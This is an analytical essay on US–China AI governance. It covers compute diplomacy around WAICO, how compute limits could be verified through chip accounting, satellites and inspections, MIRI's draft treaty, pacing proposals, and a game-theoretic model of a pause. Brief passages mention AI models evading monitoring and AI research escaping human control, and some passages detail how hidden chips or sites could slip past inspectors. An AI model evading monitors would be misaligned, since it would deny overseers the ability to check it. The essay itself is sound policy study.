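Developing countries do ask for compute. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Existing institutions had left room for a group built around that demand. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* describes a study of 15 other AI governance bodies, in which none of the eight Western or like-minded ones focused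 mainly on development.

Governments have traded help for diplomatic support before. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent when it held one of the council's rotating seats. This shows that a donor will pay more when a country's vote matters more. It does not show how many votes the money changed, and chips differ from aid because the buyer usually pays for them.

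The vote on the scientific panel is evidence against a strong link between dependence on American compute and support for American positions. American allies in Europe and Asia depend on American chips and cloud services, but they voted for the panel despite US opposition. They may have felt free to disagree because the United States had not threatened their supply over the vote and an appointment to a panel is a minor matter.

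WAICO's membership gives mixed evidence for the idea that supply wins support. Seven of the ten BRICS countries (leaving aside Saudi Arabia, whose status in the group is unclear) appear in SESEC's list from early August. The other three are Egypt, India and the United Arab Emirates. The UAE had just secured American chips on generous terms, which fits the idea. India had also joined Pax Silica, but it has a border dispute with China and other reasons to avoid a Chinese organisation. Egypt had neither a large chip deal nor a place in Pax Silica.

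In South-East Asia, by contrast, Malaysia and Indonesia became founding members of WAICO even though they were already among the top ten importers of AI chips, most of them American. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines did not sign. Vietnam and Brunei joined two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the split to differences in development needs, regulation and technology partnerships, and finds no clear regional alignment.

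In November, BIS singled out five countries for stricter chip licensing. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia belong to WAICO, but Thailand had stayed out of it and Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica, which makes it less likely that the stricter licensing was punishment for joining WAICO.

Existing political ties predict WAICO membership better than chip supplies do. The leaders of nine states, including Russia, Iran and Pakistan, issued a declaration on AI through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group in which China is a leading member. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* names the nine states, all of which are on SESEC's list. These governments were close to Beijing before WAICO had anything to distribute, so their signatures are not evidence that its offers persuaded them.

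A better test would check whether countries' votes or public positions changed after they received large deliveries of chips, compared with similar countries that received none. It is too early to run this test, because the UAE received the first batch of its new chips in May 2026 and WAICO has yet to distribute any computing power.

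## Verifying limits on AI through chips and data centres

Governments have signed many texts on AI, but none of the major ones limits how much computing a developer may use. A limit would be of little use to the United States or China unless each could check that the other was complying. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from a research group at Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. They also cite an encouraging precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, which new ways of checking missiles helped make possible.

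### Why most proposals start with chips

AI developers need computing power, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a portable drive, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) explains why checking the finished models is difficult: even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and methods for studying a model's inner workings are too unreliable to convince another party.

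Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split verification into three problems: keeping track of new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that known chips are not used for anything forbidden. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that most focus on known chips. They think the search for hidden chips would fail first.

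### Declaring chips and checking the lists

When joining an agreement, each government would declare the accelerators on its territory, with their owners and locations. As of 2026, no international agreement requires this, although companies keep inventories and the US Bureau of Industry and Security is due to receive monthly reports on some chips going to American-owned data centres in five countries. Inspectors could check a declaration without new technology by visiting a data centre and comparing serial numbers with those declared.

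Such visits cannot reveal a site that the government left off its list, but inspectors can use factory records to detect undeclared chips. The number of chips delivered to a country, minus those that have broken or left, should match the number it declared. Inspectors can also check chip production against memory purchases. If each chip carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and its maker bought 6 million stacks, the maker should be able to account for about 1 million chips. TSMC, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron hold most of the records that inspectors would need.

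Public information can already link most of the world's advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. More work could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unexplained.

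Chinese production is harder to check. Outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed fourfold, and foreign governments have no agreed way to inspect SMIC's records. Inspectors stationed at the factories could count new chips, but only three of the eight proposals include factory inspections. Inspectors would have to rely on old paperwork for chips made before they arrived. A secret factory is a smaller worry for now, because a plant that can make advanced chips is too large and complex to hide.

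### What a 5 per cent error would allow

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 accelerators and inspectors account for 95 per cent of them. That leaves 50,000. If each can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and sustains 40 per cent of that, then in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) they perform

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

A secret project as efficient as Anthropic could train a leading model in three months with chips that a 95 per cent count had missed. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

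To keep the missing chips below 10^26 FLOP over the same 90 days, inspectors could lose track of no more than about 32,000 chips, or 3.2 per cent. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they could lose track of only about 320.

The calculation makes cheating look easier than it would be. A cheat would need to link the chips closely, supply about 50 megawatts (MW) of electricity and find skilled staff willing to keep quiet, and failed experiments would use up some of the computing time. But a 5 per cent error is optimistic for China, where Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million H100-equivalents.

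### Finding hidden data centres

Large data centres are easy to see from space because of their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and could fit into 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or chillers that normally belong to a much larger building. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed the four smaller ones. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

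A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and inspectors would need the local utility to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an operator could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

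How much a hidden site matters depends on how high the limit is. Four of the eight proposals cap training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10^25. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, chose 10^27. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each cap at the chip speed in the example above.

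| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

Satellites could therefore help a great deal in verifying a ceiling of 10^27, because a site able to exceed it within a year would be very large. But that ceiling is more than ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models needed, so it would permit models well beyond them. A ceiling of 10^24 would stop such models, but a site too small to recognise from space could exceed it in a month.

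### Location checks and China's distrust of them

Chips could also report where they are. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply but not speed it up, so they cannot pass off a chip in Shanghai as one in Malaysia unless somebody has extracted its key.

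Nvidia's location software and the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require are both meant to catch smugglers. They would be less useful for an arms-control agreement, because they don't show what a chip is computing and can't locate a chip that someone has disconnected. Inspectors would still have to search for disconnected chips in person.

Beijing distrusts the idea. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but the general worry is reasonable, since a chip that sends data to an American company could show Washington where China's computing power is. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed also include kill switches, which would let somebody disable chips remotely.

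China would have more reason to trust equipment that both governments had designed and inspected. Such devices could sit outside the chip and measure its power use and network traffic, so they might also work on Huawei's Ascend chips. Whether external measurements can cover every case is still an open question.

### Inspecting sites and monitoring what runs

Seven of the eight proposals rely on inspectors at data centres, for which there are good precedents in other fields. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. But no member has ever used that right, so an AI agreement should probably rely on routine visits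 that don't require one state to accuse another.

An inspector who counts machines and traces cables still cannot tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. One way to check is to have a device on the network cable copy the data passing through, and a trusted computer later rerun a sample of the task the operator declared. If the results differ by more than rounding errors, the operator may have been running something else.

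Engineers are testing parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot for repeating work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A start-up, Lucid Computing, is testing other methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat those methods and publishes both the failures and the successes. These descriptions come from the developers, and the tests use only a few racks, a much smaller scale than a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

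Where monitoring fails, physical measures can take its place. Inspectors can remove the fast cables that join chips into a large cluster, which makes training harder but still lets small groups of chips run existing models. They can also switch off a data hall and use cameras and seals to confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, but the owner would lose all the useful work the chips could do.

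### Protecting secrets

A monitor that sees enough to identify forbidden training may also see model weights, customers' data or military work. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals build a data centre that both have inspected, possibly in a neutral country. A government could send it encrypted records of what its chips had done, and the centre would check them and report only whether the chips' use complied with the rules. Developers already use encryption and secure processors for narrower tasks, but a system that two hostile governments could trust still requires research.

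Physical inspection can put fewer secrets at risk. An inspector can confirm that a hall has no power without learning anything about the models it used to run. Governments can also keep AI data centres away from military bases, so that foreign inspectors have less to see.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed draft treaty comes from MIRI, whose founder argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing ones.

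The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would run the inspections. Both countries have to take part because neither could stop development alone. If the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pact between only these two countries might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

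| Compute used for a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of a finished model. The draft's limits would have banned two 2025 models, DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system and because better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve.

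Monitoring begins at clusters equivalent to 16 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, such a cluster would reach the lower threshold in 18 days but would take five years to reach the banned level. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity data, informants and short-notice inspections to look for existing chips. Governments would then move those chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip from the factory. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making these chips.

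The draft would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Members could use sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against countries that stayed outside the agreement and tried to build superintelligence. If those measures failed, members would disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would end the United States' lead, risk leaks during inspections and create powers that authoritarian governments might abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. A reader who thinks extinction very unlikely has little reason to accept these drawbacks, but they are easier to justify for someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, a figure the draft attributes to many experts.

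### How the Oxford report differs

Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Harack and colleagues, who include Scher, conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after about five years of serious effort.

The two conclusions differ mainly because the Oxford report addresses a harder problem. It assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that inspections must protect those secrets. It also assumes developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Under MIRI's draft, chips that inspectors cannot verify can simply be switched off. The Oxford timetable is therefore the better guide for governments that want to keep using AI on a large scale.

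| Type of agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

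The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting belongs in the last row, so the United States and China have apparently agreed on the subject where compliance would be hardest to verify. This may have made agreement easier, since neither country would have to admit inspectors.

### How control over supply helps and hinders verification

Chip production is concentrated, which gives Washington leverage over chips and also makes them easier to count. If a country refused to admit inspectors, the suppliers' governments could withhold new chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that in the worst case these governments could halt production, because there are so few factories.

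Each time Washington restricts China's supply of chips, the chips China has become harder to count. Chips that SMIC makes for Huawei never appear in TSMC's records. Smugglers deliver other chips with false paperwork, and the buyers are unlikely to declare them. If Chinese designers supply a growing share of the country's computing power, verifying a future agreement will depend less on records in Taiwan and more on access to Chinese factories.

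The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", the theory that governments can manage AI by managing computing power. The proposals for verification come from the same theory, so Beijing has one more reason to fear that Washington would use a Chinese declaration of chips to tighten the controls.

Washington could offer an amnesty for any chips that China declared when it joined the agreement, and promise not to use the declarations to enforce export rules. That would probably produce a more accurate count. But it would also reward smuggling, so many members of Congress would oppose it.

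### What a chip count misses

Developers can make better models without more chips by improving their algorithms. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. It found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas were useful.

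Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on research. Most involve watching people and organisations through rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, resident auditors, sting operations, and AI systems that review a company's code without showing it to foreign inspectors. The work is easier because perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier of AI. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If AI systems take over the research, watching people will reveal much less, because a small model can run on ordinary computers and anyone can copy it.

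McCandlish's disclosure makes this problem more urgent. He said that much of the recent improvement in AI had come from better algorithms, and that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for American rules since June 2026. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute, and large clusters may still be necessary for the most dangerous abilities. He may be right about 2026, but a fixed ceiling will become less protective each year as algorithms improve. Negotiators would have to lower it regularly, and each reduction would make hidden sites harder to find.

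### Developers' proposals for pacing AI

On 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They were concerned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it, and no company or country wanted to slow down alone. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

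The statement called for tools but set no limit or date, so it committed nobody to slowing down. OpenAI responded that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed building the tools with the White House.

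In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as an alternative to compute for setting limits on AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and a lower score means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a set score until they had reached a stated milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, though Pachocki did not suggest a specific score. A member of the AI evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought this a much better direction than compute alone because it accounts for more efficient training.

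Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he explains that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. The figures below are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Loss is another way of expressing perplexity, and the capability index combines results from many tests.

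| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure or respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning. He would combine tests of finished models with outside auditors, direct checks on whether the models can evade monitoring, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

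Perplexity would also be harder for rivals to verify than the presence of a data centre, which satellites can photograph, because nobody can measure it without access to the model. An inspector would have to run the model on text that the developer had not seen in advance, which would require something like the shared data centre in the Oxford report.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with nearly the same access as employees. He calls them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could check figures that outsiders cannot see, such as how a company divides its compute among uses, which is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But Beijing would gain no assurance from an evaluator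 it did not trust, and neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its best laboratories.

American developers have made some commitments without an international agreement. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei proposes legislation that would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers this approach to caps on compute.

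*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes that Washington coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls would keep Chinese developers short of computing power in the meantime. They would also continue to give China reasons to hide chips that a pacing agreement would require it to declare.

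## Whether a lead in computing power makes an agreement easier

Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with China on AI safety while continuing to deny it chips. Whether Washington can do both depends on how an American lead in compute affects China's willingness to sign an agreement. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that American experts disagreed about this in May 2026, when news broke that the two governments might hold AI talks. Some thought the talks required keeping or tightening chip controls, and others thought they required loosening them.

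### Keeping the lead until there is a treaty

A government signs a treaty when it prefers the treaty to what would happen otherwise. China has more reason to accept a limit on AI if it expects to lose the race, because the limit would protect it from an American victory, than if it expects to win or at least draw level. Selling China large numbers of chips before negotiations begin would therefore remove its main reason to negotiate. On this view, the United States should give up its advantage only in exchange for Chinese commitments in a treaty.

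A lead also gives the leading side time to be careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

Supporters of this view also warn against making concessions to get talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China sees America's wish for dialogue as a chance to win concessions that would help it close the gap, according to Domino Theory. People familiar with the 2024 Geneva talks, quoted in *MAD problem*, said Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety unless Washington first lifted its chip controls. McGuire's side can cite this as an attempt to win concessions in return for something China ought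 to want anyway, though critics of the controls draw the opposite lesson.

### Trading the lead while it lasts

The case for trading starts with the weaker side, which a pause would keep roughly as far behind as it is now. If China signed while it had a sixteenth of American training compute, it would stay far behind for as long as the treaty lasted, and if the treaty failed, it would resume the race from behind.

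The controls make such an offer look worse to Beijing by making it more suspicious of Washington's motives. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy to push China back as far as possible while the United States moves towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. A Chinese official who believes this will suspect that a treaty has the same purpose. The natural response is to build chips faster and sign nothing until the gap has narrowed, so the controls would delay a treaty and speed up the race.

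The lead may also lose value while Washington waits. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* says the chip controls have slowed China's progress towards parity but argues that they only postpone parity. Chatham House also doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint. In *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, Mallaby proposes giving up the controls in exchange for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI from rogue states and terrorists.

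R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talks but no binding agreement for now, because a research programme that complies with an AI treaty looks the same as one that violates it. The side that complied would be constrained while the other gained an edge by cheating. If that is right, a lead in computing power, however large, would not make a treaty safe to sign.

A lead over China in computing power should encourage China to sign a treaty by making losing the race look worse, but it also makes the treaty look worse. The dispute is about which effect is larger.

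### What earlier leads achieved

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to hand atomic energy to an international authority and give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, rejected the plan and tested its own weapon in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers.

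The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is better evidence for keeping a lead. The United States could build battleships faster than Japan could afford to, and Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to add fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The American lead helped produce an agreement that lasted 14 years, but the unequal terms also gave Japan a reason to end it.

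Fear may matter more than the balance of power in reaching an agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed in 1963, when the United States was still well ahead in warheads. AI has not yet frightened American and Chinese leaders as much.

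### A model of a pause between rivals

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the problem as a mathematical game. A leader and a follower agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while they continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind, and either side can secretly keep making its AI more capable.

The outcomes have these values, with the leader's first:

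| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan builds these values from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over what follows is worth another 4. The countries expect to share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

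Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Monitoring can change this. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret project, in findings per month, and let w be the response window, the number of months in which a discovery still comes early enough to matter. If the discovery comes in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The chance that a cheat escapes discovery for the whole window is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay when

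e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0.

The left side is what a cheat can expect to gain over an open race, and the right side is what it gains by complying. Rearranging gives

m × w ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383.

At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Monitoring must therefore produce at least 0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.0319 findings per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret project and would have a 32 per cent chance of finding it within those 12 months. That chance is just enough to deter cheating, because a cheat loses 1.5 if caught and gains 0.7 if not.

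If the follower cheated anyway, it would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, which would not reassure a cautious government. Reducing that success rate to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring.

Each country will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. The agreement is worth 1.5 more than racing, and Gan sets the loss from monitoring at 27 × m for each country, so neither will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings per month. At that rate, deterrence works only if the response window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

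### Why growing compute ends the agreement

During the pause, neither country's AI becomes more capable, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats in month 12 is no closer to the leader than it was on the first day, but it has four times as many chips and can do its own research twice as fast.

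| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

In month 18.9 the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Stronger monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth, so both countries would rather race. The agreement then collapses even if neither country has cheated and the leader's advantage in capability is unchanged.

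Cheaper monitoring could make the agreement last much longer. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, while at twice the cost it could not start. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, the agreement would end in month 10.9. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would postpone the end to month 25.5, because the agreement would then make both countries safer.

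Gan tests these conditions against Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. This pause is about three times as long as the baseline agreement. One remedy is to limit the number of new chips as well as their use, since growth in compute shortens the response window. But the countries would then also give up computing power for ordinary purposes.

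### Adding leverage to the model

Gan models chip controls as a cut in the follower's own research speed. A 25 per cent cut lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, a cut of that size would require removing about 44 per cent of the follower's compute. In Gan's equations, the cut sets the follower's research back by about five months of growth, so the agreement would last until about month 24 instead of month 18.9.

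Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas has a larger effect, lengthening catch-up time to 14.9 months. In the model, such copying accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Copying slows as the follower gets closer, so a country six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped.

Losing the lead in compute would be much worse for the agreement. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. No agreement could then start at the baseline monitoring cost. One could start at half that cost, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

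The result changes if the lead also affects how much control each country expects to have. Gan varies the leader's expected share:

| Leader's share of control | Value of the agreement to the follower | Value of racing to the follower | Response window required | Month the agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.68 | 1.12 | 5.39 months | 25.7 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| 55% | 2.32 | 0.88 | 8.94 months | 10.8 |
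| 60% | 2.14 | 0.76 | 11.15 months | 2.9 |

When the leader's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent, racing becomes less attractive to the follower, as those who want to keep the lead expect. But the agreement's value to the follower falls by more, because the world is more likely to survive under the agreement and a share of control is therefore worth more there. The follower then gains less by complying, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2.

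Gan varies the follower's research speed and the leader's share separately, but chip controls would probably affect both. If the 25 per cent cut in research speed also raised the leader's expected share to 55 per cent, the agreement would end around month 16, earlier than with no cut. If the share rose only to 53 per cent, the two effects would roughly cancel. Nobody can measure expectations that finely, so the model cannot show whether tighter controls would help.

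A leader might, however, be able to use its advantage by offering the follower a larger share under the agreement than the follower would expect in a race. In the table, the two shares are the same. If the leader expected 55 per cent in a race but offered an equal share under the agreement, the agreement would last until about month 18, or month 23 with the cut in research speed. This calculation, which goes beyond the cases in Gan's paper, suggests that the lead helps most when the leader is willing to give up some of its benefits.

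Chips are an awkward incentive for such a deal, because they would also help the follower break out of it. The access to chips offered in Belfield's plan therefore suits countries far from the frontier better than it suits the closest rival. China could instead receive access to AI services, or computing time in data centres that both governments inspect.

A leader can also use its advantage to reduce risk without a treaty. In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research reduces the risk of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, close to the 27 per cent for a joint pause of the same length. But this result depends on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the simulation's highest level of AI. If the follower's programme remains dangerous, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

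### How far to trust the numbers

Gan chose the game's inputs, including the values placed on survival and control and the cost of monitoring, without measurements or other evidence. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

The dates change greatly when Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the simulation, where racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe and the full joint pause carries 2.3 per cent. At first, restarting the race is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so an agreement can work from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only until month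 0.1.

The value of a breakout is also an assumption. A follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the highest level first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a military or cyber operation.

Another assumption of the game is that a government always responds when it discovers cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. If a cheating government expected a response to only half of all discoveries, monitoring would have to produce 0.084 findings per month at the start. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring, so no agreement could begin.

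Earlier models of technology races leave out this clock. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could move faster by taking less care over safety, and found that knowing more about each other's capabilities could make the teams take more risks, since a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to hurry. Gan also cites work by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager on how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects risk. Transparency might therefore make cheating harder but make a race more dangerous if the agreement failed.

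### When inspection is itself a threat

In Gan's model, the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the risk it poses to a country's security is usually the bigger obstacle. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. If no level of inspection satisfies both conditions, the two countries will keep arming even though a deal could leave both better off.

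Their cases include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. Limits on large warships worked better because governments could check them through espionage.

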